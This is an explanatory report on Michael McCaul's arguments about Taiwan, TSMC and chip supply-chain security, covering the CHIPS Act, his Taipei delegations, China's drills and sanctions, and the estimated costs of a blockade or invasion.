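# Michael McCaul on Taiwan, TSMC and the security of chip supply chains

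## Taiwan's chip factories and McCaul's bill to bring production to the United States

Michael McCaul is a Republican who has represented a Texas district between Austin and Houston in the US House of Representatives since 2005. A former federal prosecutor, he chaired the House Homeland Security Committee from 2013 to 2019, then became the senior Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee and chaired it from January 2023 to January 2025. His rank there gave him a say over US arms sales to other governments, including Taiwan's. In September 2025 he announced he would not run again, so in December 2026 he is in the last weeks of his final term.

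McCaul argues that the United States has a direct stake in Taiwan, the self-governed island that China claims, partly because factories there make most of the world's most advanced computer chips. He therefore supports two policies that are in tension. He wants Washington to arm Taiwan to deter a Chinese attack, and he wants a good part of the chipmaking done in the United States in case deterrence fails.

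### TSMC and leading-edge chips

The factories that worry McCaul belong to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Morris Chang founded in 1987 to make chips that other companies design. The industry calls such a firm a foundry, and a chip factory a fab. TSMC says its chips go into more than 12,000 products and that over 500 companies buy from it. Nvidia, AMD and Apple design processors and leave the manufacturing to foundries.

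This division of labour exists largely because fabs are expensive. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, estimated in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021) that building a fab for advanced logic chips and running it for ten years costs $30 billion to $40 billion. A foundry can spread that cost over many customers, but few firms can bear it alone. By 2021 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips on the most advanced processes.

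Logic chips do the calculating in a device, while memory chips store data. Chipmakers sort logic chips by the generation of the manufacturing process, and name the generations in nanometres (nm): 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and, since late 2025, 2 nm. These names no longer correspond to the size of any particular feature on the chip. Each new generation fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area and uses less power for the same work. A leading-edge chip is a logic chip from the newest of these generations.

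AI processors need such chips because training or running a large model requires doing an enormous number of simple calculations at once, and a chip's transistor count and power use limit how many it can do. American companies design most of these processors but do not own the fabs that make them. After fabrication, a packaging plant usually has to mount several pieces of silicon beside stacks of fast memory and wire them together to make an AI processor. TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan too.

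Commentators have called this concentration Taiwan's "silicon shield" since at least 2000. The theory is that China, which bought more than $100 billion worth of Taiwanese chips in 2021, would damage its own industry by attacking the island, and that the United States would fight to keep its supply. In this theory, both prospects deter China's leaders, who would lose more than they gained by attacking.

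### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

McCaul usually cites Taiwan's share of advanced chip production to make his case. "Currently 90% of all the advanced semiconductors are manufactured in Taiwan," he wrote in a Fox News op-ed in July 2022, and he repeated the figure in another op-ed the next month. He gave no source either time, but the figure is consistent with the one BCG and SIA published the year before, which many others have also rounded to 90%.

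BCG and SIA counted the installed capacity of the world's chip factories in 2019 by location. Taiwan had 92 percent of the capacity for logic chips made on processes below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8 percent. These chips made up only 2 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. Taiwan's share of capacity for all chips was 20 percent. For logic chips made on 10 to 22 nm processes, the United States led with 43 percent of capacity, and Taiwan had 28 percent.

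McCaul uses the figure more loosely than its source does. In the Fox News piece he introduces it by describing chips that run "everything from your toaster to your cell phone to fighter jets", but toasters don't need leading-edge chips. Earlier in 2022, also arguing for his bill, he had blamed the lack of new cars on a shortage of chips. BCG and SIA traced part of that shortage to power failures in Texas and a fire at a fab in Japan, which were unrelated to Taiwan's dominance in leading-edge chips.

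A small share of capacity can still matter a great deal. BCG and SIA estimated that if all of Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, the foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers would lose $490 billion. They estimated that permanently replacing the foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. These estimates cover older chips as well as leading-edge ones, and they predate the AI boom. SIA also had an interest, since the report recommended government incentives for the companies SIA represents.

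The share has hardly moved since. In May 2026 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, still put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 percent in *All-In on AI*. The comparison is rough because the 10 nm cutoff now includes chips that are several generations old, and the Stimson Center did not give its own cutoff. McCaul's 90 percent was nevertheless a sound round number for the leading edge in 2022 and remains one. It is wrong only if a listener takes "advanced semiconductors" to mean chips in general.

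### The CHIPS for America Act

McCaul introduced the CHIPS for America Act in the House in June 2020, and Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a version in the Senate. The legislation aimed to bring chip production back to the United States (onshoring) through tax incentives and federal grants.

The bill relied on incentives because new fabs cost more to build and run in the United States than in Asia. BCG and SIA put the difference at roughly 25 to 50 percent and attributed 40 to 70 percent of it to government incentives. Taiwan covered an estimated 25 to 30 percent of a new fab's ten-year cost, while American incentives covered 10 to 15 percent. On those numbers, a subsidy could remove much of the disadvantage, but not the part due to higher labour and construction costs.

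McCaul has described the bill's origin in different ways. In a March 2022 podcast interview, he said that it built on work with Robert O'Brien, President Trump's national security adviser, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo "on getting TSMC out of Taiwan and going into Arizona" (Allen, 2022, *Rep. Michael McCaul Assesses Threat China, Russia Pose to US*). At the Aspen Security Forum, he said that the importance of chips "was called to my attention" while he was working with the administration (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Discusses Securing our Supply Chain of National Security Products*). By August 2022, he was calling the law "my idea two years ago".

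The dates support the more modest version. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, then a $12 billion project, on May 15, 2020, about a month before the bill existed. Keith Krach, an under secretary of state, had brokered the deal with his team and then worked with Cornyn and Warner on legislation to fund more such projects. McCaul was the bill's original sponsor in the House and one of several people who can fairly claim credit for it. TSMC added a site abroad but kept building at home, so it did not get "out of Taiwan".

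Congress quickly included the substance of the bill in the defence authorisation act for 2021, but the act only set up the programme. Funding it required a separate appropriation, which took until the summer of 2022. In February 2022 the House passed the America COMPETES Act, a much larger package that included McCaul's bill. He was scathing about the rest of the package, telling Allen that it had come out of the Speaker's office late at night with little input from the committees and with "a lot of poison pills in it". His main example was $8 billion for the United Nations, which he called a slush fund that could pay for batteries and solar panels from Xinjiang, where he accuses China of genocide. He expected to be one of the negotiators from the two chambers, and hoped they would remove such provisions and keep the chip incentives and the research funding.

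McCaul backed the narrower bill that emerged. In the op-ed for Fox News, he urged colleagues to vote for the bill, which members called "CHIPS Plus", and pointed out that companies taking the money could not support the manufacture of advanced chips in China. The Senate passed the bill on July 27, 2022, and the House passed it the next day by 243 votes to 187. McCaul was one of only 24 Republicans who voted for it, and all 187 votes against it came from Republicans. President Biden signed it into law as the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, while China was holding military drills around Taiwan.

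In the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and about $13 billion for research and training. Chipmakers also got a 25 percent tax credit on their investments in manufacturing. News reports often describe the Act as a $280 billion law, but that figure is roughly everything it authorised, and most of it was for public research in other fields, which later Congresses could choose whether to fund. By March 2026 the Commerce Department had made 46 final awards to 39 companies, worth more than $29.5 billion, according to a House subcommittee memo reported by CIO Dive.

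McCaul presents the law as a matter of national security, but it also benefited his constituents. Samsung has a plant in his district, and he ended his August op-ed by calling the law a big win for Texas.

### How far production has moved

TSMC's campus in Phoenix is the best test of the policy because it is the project McCaul has named from the start. Its first fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. A phone may hold several of these chips, and Apple has not said what share of its supply they represent.

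TSMC is still building the rest of the campus. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, that the company would start installing equipment in the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and in the third in September 2027. TSMC aims for volume production of 3 nm chips at the second fab in the second half of 2027, and of 2 nm chips at the third by the end of the decade. The company was preparing the site of a fourth fab in July and broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026, without giving a production date.

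TSMC's Arizona site brings in a small share of the company's revenue. 何 (2026), in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*, put the site's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at just over 40 billion New Taiwan dollars. That was a little over 3 percent of TSMC's total of about 1.2 trillion. The site is profitable, even though an American fab was expected to be much more expensive. But some of the AI chips it makes, for customers such as Nvidia, still have to be flown back to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, and these chips will depend on Taiwan until it opens.

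Promised investment has grown much faster than output. TSMC planned in 2020 to invest $12 billion, had raised that to $65 billion by the time Trump returned to office, and added $100 billion in March 2025. Under a January 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will provide credit guarantees for at least $250 billion more, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. The department called the investments new, but they include the $100 billion that TSMC committed in 2025, according to Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026).

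The agreement uses tariffs rather than the subsidies in McCaul's bill. Section 232 of US trade law lets the president tax imports on national-security grounds. Under the agreement, a Taiwanese company building fabs in the United States may import chips free of these duties, up to 2.5 times the capacity it is adding. The limit falls to 1.5 times once the fabs are complete. A broader agreement covering tariffs, other trade barriers and procurement followed in February, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

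In July 2026 TSMC committed another $100 billion, bringing its total to $265 billion and 12 fabs and packaging plants. The Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, credited the January deal for the announcement, while TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, cited demand from American customers. In December, Wei mentioned the $100 billion again at the groundbreaking, and Trump added it a second time to reach $365 billion. The company's figure is still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), although the White House stood by the higher one.

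It is hard to say how much of this McCaul can credit to his bill. The first fab came before it, and the two largest additions came under a president who preferred tariffs. Still, the United States had almost no capacity below 10 nm in 2022, and BCG later forecast that the US share of world capacity in that class would reach 28 percent by 2032. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University used the same figure when he told a House hearing in May 2026 that the Act had made "visible progress". The Trump administration has a more ambitious goal, though not a directly comparable one. It wants domestic fabs to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029. That looks out of reach, because only one of TSMC's US fabs will have been running for more than about 18 months by then.

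### Whether onshoring weakens Taiwan's protection

The most serious objection to McCaul's position is that his bill weakens his own argument for defending Taiwan. If Americans should care about an invasion because their chips come from the island, each new fab in Phoenix gives them a little less reason to care. Many people in Taiwan share this worry. The Stimson Center reported that the Trump administration's forceful approach to onshoring had reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States and raised doubts about the silicon shield.

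Some doubt that Taiwan's chip industry does much to deter China. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, has argued that China's leaders do not weigh losses in the way that people in democracies expect, so the prospect of losing chips may not hold them back. If Pottinger is right, moving production to the United States would do little to make China more willing to attack. But Taiwan's chips are also supposed to give the United States a reason to fight for the island, and a domestic supply could weaken that reason whatever Beijing thinks.

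The usual reply is that Taiwan will remain indispensable anyway. TSMC already makes 2 nm chips in volume in Taiwan and does not expect to do so in Arizona until about the end of the decade. More than 300 companies on the island cover every step from design to testing. The Stimson Center argued that this cluster would be hard to copy and that joint investment in AI could tie American interests to Taiwan more closely. The tariff terms of January 2026 also imply lasting dependence, since a company that has finished its American fabs could import up to three chips duty-free for every two it could make in the United States.

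That is a good answer for the next several years, but only because onshoring is slow and partial, so it is awkward for a politician who wants onshoring to succeed. A better defence would specify how much production the United States needs at home. SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* set a limited target of enough advanced logic capacity for American defence, aerospace and critical infrastructure. It estimated that full self-sufficiency in every region would take at least $1 trillion in extra investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. A country that made the chips for its own weapons but still bought most of its AI processors from Taiwan would be safer than it was in 2020, but would have nearly as much to lose from an invasion.

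McCaul has not drawn that line. He did not address the objection in either of his 2022 op-eds, in the interview with Allen or in his reported remarks at Aspen. There he said only that production should move to the United States or to "our allied nations". He came closest to answering the objection when he told Allen, before they discussed the bill, that China could overrun Taiwan in a matter of days unless the United States supplied anti-ship and anti-aircraft weapons and sea mines as a deterrent. If weapons are what deter China, Taiwan can lose some of its hold on chipmaking without weakening that deterrent. But American voters would still need a reason to send the weapons, and the 90 percent figure is a large part of the reason he gives them.

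## The April 2023 delegation to Taipei

McCaul made that case at length in April 2023, when he led a delegation of eight House members to Taiwan three months after becoming chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. China imposed sanctions on him within a week of the visit.

The delegation of six Republicans, including McCaul, and two Democrats came at the Taiwanese government's invitation. Young Kim, a California Republican, chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Indo-Pacific subcommittee, and Ami Bera, a California Democrat, was its senior minority member. The other Republicans were French Hill, Guy Reschenthaler, Michael Lawler and Nathaniel Moran, and the other Democrat was Madeleine Dean. The delegation planned to meet business leaders and officials to discuss economic and defence ties, according to the committee's *McCaul Leads Bipartisan Delegation to Taiwan* (2023).

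### Three days in Taipei

Taiwan was one stop on a longer tour. The members had visited the US military's Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii and the bombers on Guam, and had met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea. They landed in Taipei on Thursday, April 6, hours after Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met House Speaker Kevin McCarthy in California.

At the airport, McCaul said the United States would "harden" Taiwan so that China would think twice about invading, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. He said the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law behind Washington's unofficial relationship with the island, allows the United States to arm Taiwan, but that the American people would ultimately decide whether to defend it. He also said Chinese officials had sent all the members threatening messages, according to Taiwan News.

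On Friday the Taiwan External Trade Development Council, which promotes Taiwanese exports, hosted a working breakfast for the delegation with chip and defence companies. Taiwan News did not name the companies, but McCaul told reporters later that day that he had met executives that morning from TSMC and GlobalWafers, which makes the silicon discs that fabs turn into chips. TSMC was therefore very probably at the breakfast, though the delegation may have met its executives separately.

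The people at the breakfast discussed how companies were reorganising their supply chains after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and said they wanted the two economies to cooperate more closely. The chip executives also asked the delegation to end double taxation, according to the Central News Agency's *U.S. 'absolutely needs' to expedite weapons delivery to Taiwan* (2023). The United States and Taiwan have no tax treaty, so a Taiwanese company that expands in America can owe tax on the same profits in both places. McCaul promised to work on the tax problem and also called for a free-trade agreement, Liu reported in *US determined to stand with Taiwan, McCaul says*.

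The delegation also visited the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, on Friday. McCaul was the first chairman of his committee to visit the main chamber since the Taiwan Relations Act became law. At a press conference there, he was asked about a warning TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had given three weeks earlier that Washington was leaving Taiwan out of "friendshoring", its effort to move chip production to friendly countries. McCaul did not answer directly and talked about double taxation instead.

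Tsai returned to Taiwan that day and hosted the delegation for lunch on Saturday. *President Tsai hosts luncheon for delegation led by US House Foreign Affairs* (2023), from Taiwan's Presidential Office, gives McCaul's speech in full. He spoke almost entirely about democracy and defence, and mentioned the chip executives once, in passing. He recalled Tsai telling him in New York in 2019 that Xi Jinping, China's leader, thought democracy was dysfunctional, and said that Xi was wrong. He told Tsai, "I promise you, Madam President, we will deliver those weapons," and added that the United States would train Taiwan's military.

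### "Owns or breaks"

McCaul told the press that freedom and democracy were reason enough to support Taiwan, but that, "if that doesn't persuade people", the island also had 90 percent of the world's capacity to make advanced chips (Fox News, 2023). If an invader seized or broke that capacity, he said, the result would be "a world of hurt and a global depression".

He repeated the argument on NBC's "Meet the Press" on Sunday, April 9. He told the host, Chuck Todd, that the whole world would suffer if China invaded and "either owns or breaks" TSMC, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on Meet the Press* (2023). He had been using the phrase since at least February, when he told McIntyre (2023), in *New House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Michael McCaul has China on his mind*, that China would "own or break" the industry and cause a depression. In Taipei he made it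 part of a longer argument that Americans who cared about democracy already had a reason to support Taiwan and those who didn't had an economic one, so both groups should want to deter an attack.

The dangers McCaul described were to trade, the supply of advanced chips and the world economy. He did not mention AI in his speech at the lunch, in the extracts his committee published from the NBC interview or in the remarks reporters quoted from his press conferences. He spoke about it the following month.

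A week after the trip, McCaul told Fox News that if China owned or broke Taiwan's fabs, it would "either way" become the most dominating economic and military force on the planet, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on Fox News' "Sunday Morning Futures"* (2023). Capturing the fabs might have that result if China could run them, because it could then decide who received the chips. But if the fabs stopped working, nobody would receive their chips, including the Chinese companies that buy from Taiwan. China would then become dominant only if the United States suffered much more than China did, and McCaul gave no reason to expect that.

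McCaul didn't put a figure on the depression either. BCG and SIA estimated that electronics makers would lose $490 billion in revenue in a year without Taiwan's foundries, which would severely hurt one industry but would not by itself be a depression. A depression is more plausible if a war also stopped shipping through the Taiwan Strait. McCaul did bring up trade, but he said on NBC that about 50 percent of international trade passed through the strait and a week later said 60 percent, without giving a source for either number.

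During the visit McCaul called the chip industry "very vulnerable to invasion" and said of the American push to move the supply chain out of Taiwan that "the window's closing". His public remarks made some Taiwanese officials uneasy, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2023), although they were unhappier with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, who had called American dependence on Taiwan's chips "unsafe". The officials had privately asked their American counterparts to tone down such warnings.

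They feared that talk of an invasion could hurt TSMC even if no invasion came. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had cut its holding in TSMC by 86 percent because of tension with China, but it did so in the last quarter of 2022, before McCaul's trip. Of the 40 analysts covering TSMC, 39 still rated its shares a buy or the equivalent. Kung Ming-hsin, a Taiwanese minister who sat on TSMC's board, said that chip designers would not move their orders over a war that might never happen, because they could fall behind rivals who stayed.

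The political risk to Tsai looks more serious than the commercial one. The opposition Kuomintang was accusing her of letting the United States hollow out Taiwan's economy, citing TSMC's plants in Arizona. A presidential election was nine months away, and McCaul worried that China would try to influence it. Tsai's opponents could attack her party with his remarks about moving the supply chain.

### Weapons, training and Ukraine

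McCaul wanted to deter an invasion. He said on NBC that Xi had to understand that invading would hurt him more than holding back, "both militarily and economically", and would damage his standing in the world. To deter Xi, McCaul proposed delivering weapons faster, expanding the training of Taiwan's forces and making sure that Russia failed in Ukraine.

McCaul said in an interview that he had approved 22 weapons sales more than three years earlier and that the weapons had yet to reach Taiwan. In Vote Smart's partial transcript, he says "Twenty-two weapon systems" and implies that none had arrived. His committee's version changed "systems" to "sales" and inserted "completely", so the weapons had yet to "[completely] get into Taiwan". The edited claim is weaker because it allows for partial deliveries. At an earlier hearing, McCaul had counted about ten delayed systems, according to the House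 Foreign Affairs Committee.

The Central News Agency's *'We will deliver those weapons,' U.S. lawmaker promises President Tsai* (2023) put the arms backlog at about $19 billion in December 2022, and Kim had told a hearing in February that it was $21 billion. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, blamed the pandemic and strained supply chains. McCaul suggested that Congress could move Taiwan up the queue, or that the United States could persuade other countries to hand over weapons they already had.

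Approval is also only an early step in a sale. On April 18 Taiwan announced that it planned to buy up to 400 Harpoon anti-ship missiles under a deal approved in 2020, according to *Tracking China's April 2023 Military Exercises around Taiwan* (2023), a daily chronology from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. So part of the three years that McCaul complained about could pass before a manufacturer had a firm order.

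His third method partly competed with his first. He called a failure for Putin in Ukraine "the best deterrence" to Xi, because it would show how much an invader could lose. But Reuters (2024) reported that Taiwan was waiting for Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and other weapons while manufacturers supplied Ukraine. McIntyre had raised this problem with McCaul in February, citing an estimate that the United States would need 18 years to replace its own Stingers. McCaul replied that some of the weapons Taiwan needed were different and that the defence industry had to build faster. That answer is reasonable over several years, but it did little for Taiwan if China attacked sooner, as he thought it might. American support for Ukraine wasn't secure either. Days after the trip, he said that further aid might depend on how well Ukraine's spring offensive went, according to NY1 (2023).

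McCaul also told McIntyre that Ukraine could fight for itself if it had the arms, but that Taiwan "cannot fight this war alone, even if we gave them the weapons." If so, deterrence depends heavily on whether Xi expects the United States to fight. At the airport, McCaul had left the decision whether to fight to the American people, and he told Fox News that sending US troops was "on the table". He may therefore need the chip argument to persuade Americans to go to war, as well as to justify arms sales.

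McCaul expected China to begin by trying to influence the January 2024 election and take over the island "without a shot fired", and to turn to a blockade or an invasion if that failed. Anti-ship missiles are no defence against election interference. Lai Ching-te, Tsai's vice president, whom the delegation had met, won the election. The delegation came home with one new idea for dealing with a blockade or an invasion, to give Taiwan better surveillance and access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. McCaul said that Tsai was very interested.

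When McCaul returned to Taipei in May 2024, more than a year after making his promise at the lunch, he said that the weapons were finally on their way.

### China's drills

On the morning of the lunch, China's military announced three days of exercises around Taiwan, called "Joint Sword", and described them as a warning against "collusion" between Taiwanese separatists and outside forces. McCaul told NBC that China was responding to his delegation as well as to Tsai's trip. CSIS treated the exercises as a response to Tsai's meeting with McCarthy, and the timing fits, because they began the day after she returned home.

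CSIS's daily figures come from Taiwan's defence ministry, which detected 71 Chinese aircraft and 9 ships on April 8, 70 aircraft and 11 ships on April 9, and a record 91 aircraft and 12 ships on April 10. Fox News's lower figures of 42 planes and eight warships match the ministry's count at 11 a.m. on April 8.

On April 16 McCaul said that "ten battleships", an aircraft carrier and 70 fighter jets had threatened the delegation and Tsai "the entire time we were in Taiwan". His numbers are about right for April 8 and 9, although the warships were mostly destroyers and frigates, and some of the aircraft were there to refuel or direct the others. He was wrong about the duration, because the exercises started on the last day of the three-day visit, although the carrier had been in the region since April 5.

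McCaul said that the drills had "no deterrent effect on us" and would "only firm up our resolve". This is awkward for his own policy, because if a Chinese show of force makes Americans more determined, an American one might do the same to China's leaders. Fox News reported that some of the delegation accepted that Beijing could see stronger alliances as aggressive and escalate. McCaul could answer that exercises only send a message, while missiles on the island would sink ships and so make an invasion more damaging to China. That argument supports the arms deliveries better than the high-profile visits.

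### The sanctions of April 13

China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on McCaul on April 13. They froze any assets he had in China, barred organisations and individuals there from dealing with him, and banned him from entering the country. China Daily's *US lawmaker sanctioned for interference* (2023) reports that the ministry accused him of frequently interfering in China's internal affairs. The ministry also said that his visit had encouraged supporters of Taiwanese independence and violated the one-China principle and the three joint communiqués, the agreements on which US-China relations are based.

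Under Beijing's one-China principle, Taiwan is part of China and foreign officials should not deal with its government. The US one-China policy is different. VOA's *Top US House Foreign Affairs Lawmaker in Taiwan Thursday* (2023) explained that Washington recognises Beijing as China's only legal government but does not recognise its sovereignty over Taiwan, and that it has never agreed to stop meeting Taiwanese leaders. On the American reading, then, the visit broke no commitment. But McCaul's language went further than the policy. At the lunch he spoke of Chinese aggression against "your nation" and of the future of "our two nations", and Beijing objects to anything that treats Taiwan as a separate country.

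The sanctions had little practical effect. Axios' *China sanctions senior U.S. lawmaker McCaul for visiting Taiwan* called such measures "largely symbolic", since few members of Congress had been to China in recent years or were known to hold assets there. McCaul called the sanctions "a badge of honor" and said they helped the United States by drawing attention to its partners and to Chinese aggression.

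In May 2023, McCaul said that the military had informed him of the sanctions "as I left", according to Fox Business' *GOP rep. warns US over tech making China the most 'dominating power'* (2023), but China announced them five days after the visit ended.

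## The May 2024 warning that an invasion would shut down chip production

McCaul returned to Taipei with a second delegation on May 26, 2024, six days after Lai Ching-te became president. Two days earlier, China had finished "Joint Sword-2024A", an exercise around the island. Its defence ministry described the drills as "punishment" for Lai's stance on Taiwan's independence, as Elkind (2024) reported in *China's threats, 'naked aggression' loom large*.

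The six members were the first congressional delegation to meet Lai as president, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Returns from Taiwan with Bipartisan Delegation*. Young Kim came again, joined by the Republicans Joe Wilson and Andy Barr and the Democrats Jimmy Panetta and Chrissy Houlahan.

McCaul told Lai that China had sent 111 aircraft and 46 warships, according to Asia Times' *US lawmakers vow more arms for Taiwan's Lai* (2024). Judging by the number of ships and planes, he thought the drills were probably the most provocative he had seen. CNN's *US lawmakers vow to bolster Taiwan's defense with bipartisan visit* (2024) described them more modestly, as China's largest in more than a year.

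McCaul told a press briefing on Monday that the drills were a preview of a blockade and that Taiwan needed Harpoon missiles and submarines to deter one, Taiwan News reported. Chung's *US lawmaker warns Beijing against 'unprovoked attack' on Taiwan* quotes him as saying that if China invaded without provocation, the response would be up to the American people, Congress and "my committee that has the power to declare war". The Constitution gives that power to Congress as a whole.

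### The Fox News interview and TSMC's message

McCaul was gloomier in an interview Fox News published on May 28. He repeated his 90 percent figure and said that if China invaded, he didn't "see a scenario where that survives", referring to Taiwan's advanced chipmaking. He was imagining an attack that went from a blockade to cyberattacks to heavy bombing. He said that even to maintain the fabs, "they're gonna have to be relying on the United States for parts", presumably meaning China.

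He added: "I think right now, we will probably lose." By "we" he seems to have meant the United States as well as Taiwan, which is a starker admission than his 2023 remark that Taiwan could not fight alone. Fox News also reported that he referred to comments by Xi about a possible invasion by 2027. That date comes from American officials. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson told the Senate that the threat could arrive within six years, and the US military believed Xi wanted his forces ready by 2027, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Xi could want his forces ready by then without planning to invade.

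In June 2024, McCaul told a Dallas television station that he had met TSMC and that "their report was if China invades, we will shut down" (WFAA's *U.S. House Foreign Affairs Chair McCaul*). He didn't say when TSMC told him this. He had met its executives in April 2023, and his committee's summary of the 2024 trip mentions no meeting with the company.

Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time of the Fox News interview, had made a similar point in a CNN interview that aired in July 2022. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said, according to the Taipei Times. An invasion would leave the factory "not operable", he said, because it needs a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis (NBC Bay Area). McCaul's version sounds like a decision by the company, which an occupier might force managers to reverse. Liu was describing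 a loss of foreign supplies, such as Dutch spare parts, that would stop production even if TSMC cooperated.

### From election interference to invasion

At a Texas Tribune event in September 2023, McCaul gave his fullest account of how an attack might unfold. He said that if Tsai's party won the coming election, Xi would blockade Taiwan, cut "the sea cable", launch a massive cyberattack and then own or break the fabs (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ICYMI* (2023)).

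Election interference, which McCaul expected to come first, would not shut down any fabs. If it eventually gave Beijing control of Taiwan without a fight, the machines and engineers would still be in place, so this is the most likely way for China to end up owning a working TSMC. Even then, Bloomberg Economics (2026) suggested, Washington might extend its export controls to the island. Lai won the presidency, but his party lost its majority in the legislature, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 9 Taiwan* (2024). Beijing disliked Lai, but without a majority he had less power to raise defence spending.

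A blockade would stop Taiwan from exporting finished chips and importing raw materials. Bloomberg Economics expected chip inventories to run out within weeks, although according to an industry report described by Mickle, many of the biggest American technology companies could last several months. The fabs could restart once the blockade lifted, but exports from fabs that had stood idle might take months to resume. Taiwan also imports most of its energy. In July 2026 its economics ministry dismissed a warning from Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, that an energy disruption there could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026)). McCaul was right to take a blockade seriously. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) found that recent Chinese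 exercises focused more on isolating the island than on landing on it.

Cutting cables would hurt the fabs less directly. Taiwan's chip industry uses international data links to transfer design files, coordinate suppliers and oversee manufacturing in real time, according to *Jason Hsu Testimony* (Hsu, 2026). McCaul spoke of one cable, but Taiwan has several, and Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, acknowledged some redundancy. He said repairs take more than 40 days on average in peacetime and would be "nearly impossible" in a war, and that satellites could not replace the lost capacity (Taipei Times). The Starlink proposal McCaul brought home in 2023 might therefore keep the government in contact with its forces, but it would not carry all the data the fabs need.

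An invasion would add physical damage to all these problems. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its economic centres, so even precise strikes might hit fabs, and Bloomberg Economics pointed out that engineers might not come to work during a siege. McCaul's forecast is reasonable for a full-scale invasion, but "no scenario" is too strong, because a blockade alone could leave the buildings and machines intact.

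### Whether China could run captured fabs

TSMC prints its smallest transistors with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and the Dutch government bans their sale to China. If Chinese troops captured TSMC's fabs undamaged, ASML could shut the machines off remotely, according to unnamed people quoted in a Bloomberg story that TechCentral republished on May 21, 2024, a week before McCaul's interview. They also said that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML and TSMC declined to comment.

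The dependence goes well beyond one machine. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists design software from the United States, South Korea and Europe, lithography equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, and specialty chemicals from Japan. McCaul was therefore right about parts but took too narrow a view of where they come from. An embargo would work only if the Dutch and Japanese governments joined it.

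China might still gain something from an invasion. ASML's reported remote shutoff covers only its EUV machines, and Huawei has made a competitive smartphone with chips made on older ASML equipment. The Truman Project's *Saving Taiwan's Silicon Scientists* warns that Beijing could coerce captured engineers into working for it. Their knowledge might speed up China's own chip industry over several years, but it would not keep TSMC's newest production lines running in the meantime.

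The United States might itself destroy the fabs if China invaded. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, said in 2023 that America and its allies would never let the factories "fall into Chinese hands" (Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023)).

This undercuts McCaul's earlier warnings. In 2022 he told Secretary of State Antony Blinken that if China took Taiwan it could "weaponize the semiconductor supply chain" (House Foreign Affairs Committee), and in May 2023 he told Fox Business that "they would own the market". Both warnings depend on China being able to run the fabs. If none of them survives an invasion and any repair depends on American parts, China would have no leading-edge chips to sell or withhold. It could then "own" the industry, rather than "break" it, only if Taiwan gave in without a war.

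A narrower version of the market warning holds for older chips. Bloomberg Economics put China's share of world capacity for these chips at 32 percent, and buyers would depend more on Chinese suppliers if Taiwan's fabs stopped. But China's added market power would come from factories it already owns.

### What the lost supply would cost

If China could not run the fabs, the remaining danger is the loss of their output. The two main estimates of that loss differ considerably, partly because they are based on different assumptions.

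| Estimate | Main assumptions | US GDP | Chinese GDP | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, blockade | Lasts a year; Taiwan's chips cut off; 50% US-China tariffs | −3.2% | −8.9% | −5.3% |
| Bloomberg Economics, war | Lasts a year; US fights; no US-China trade; Asian shipping disrupted | −6.6% | −11% | −9.6% |
| 2022 industry report described by Mickle | Taiwan's chips cut off | −11% | −16% | — |

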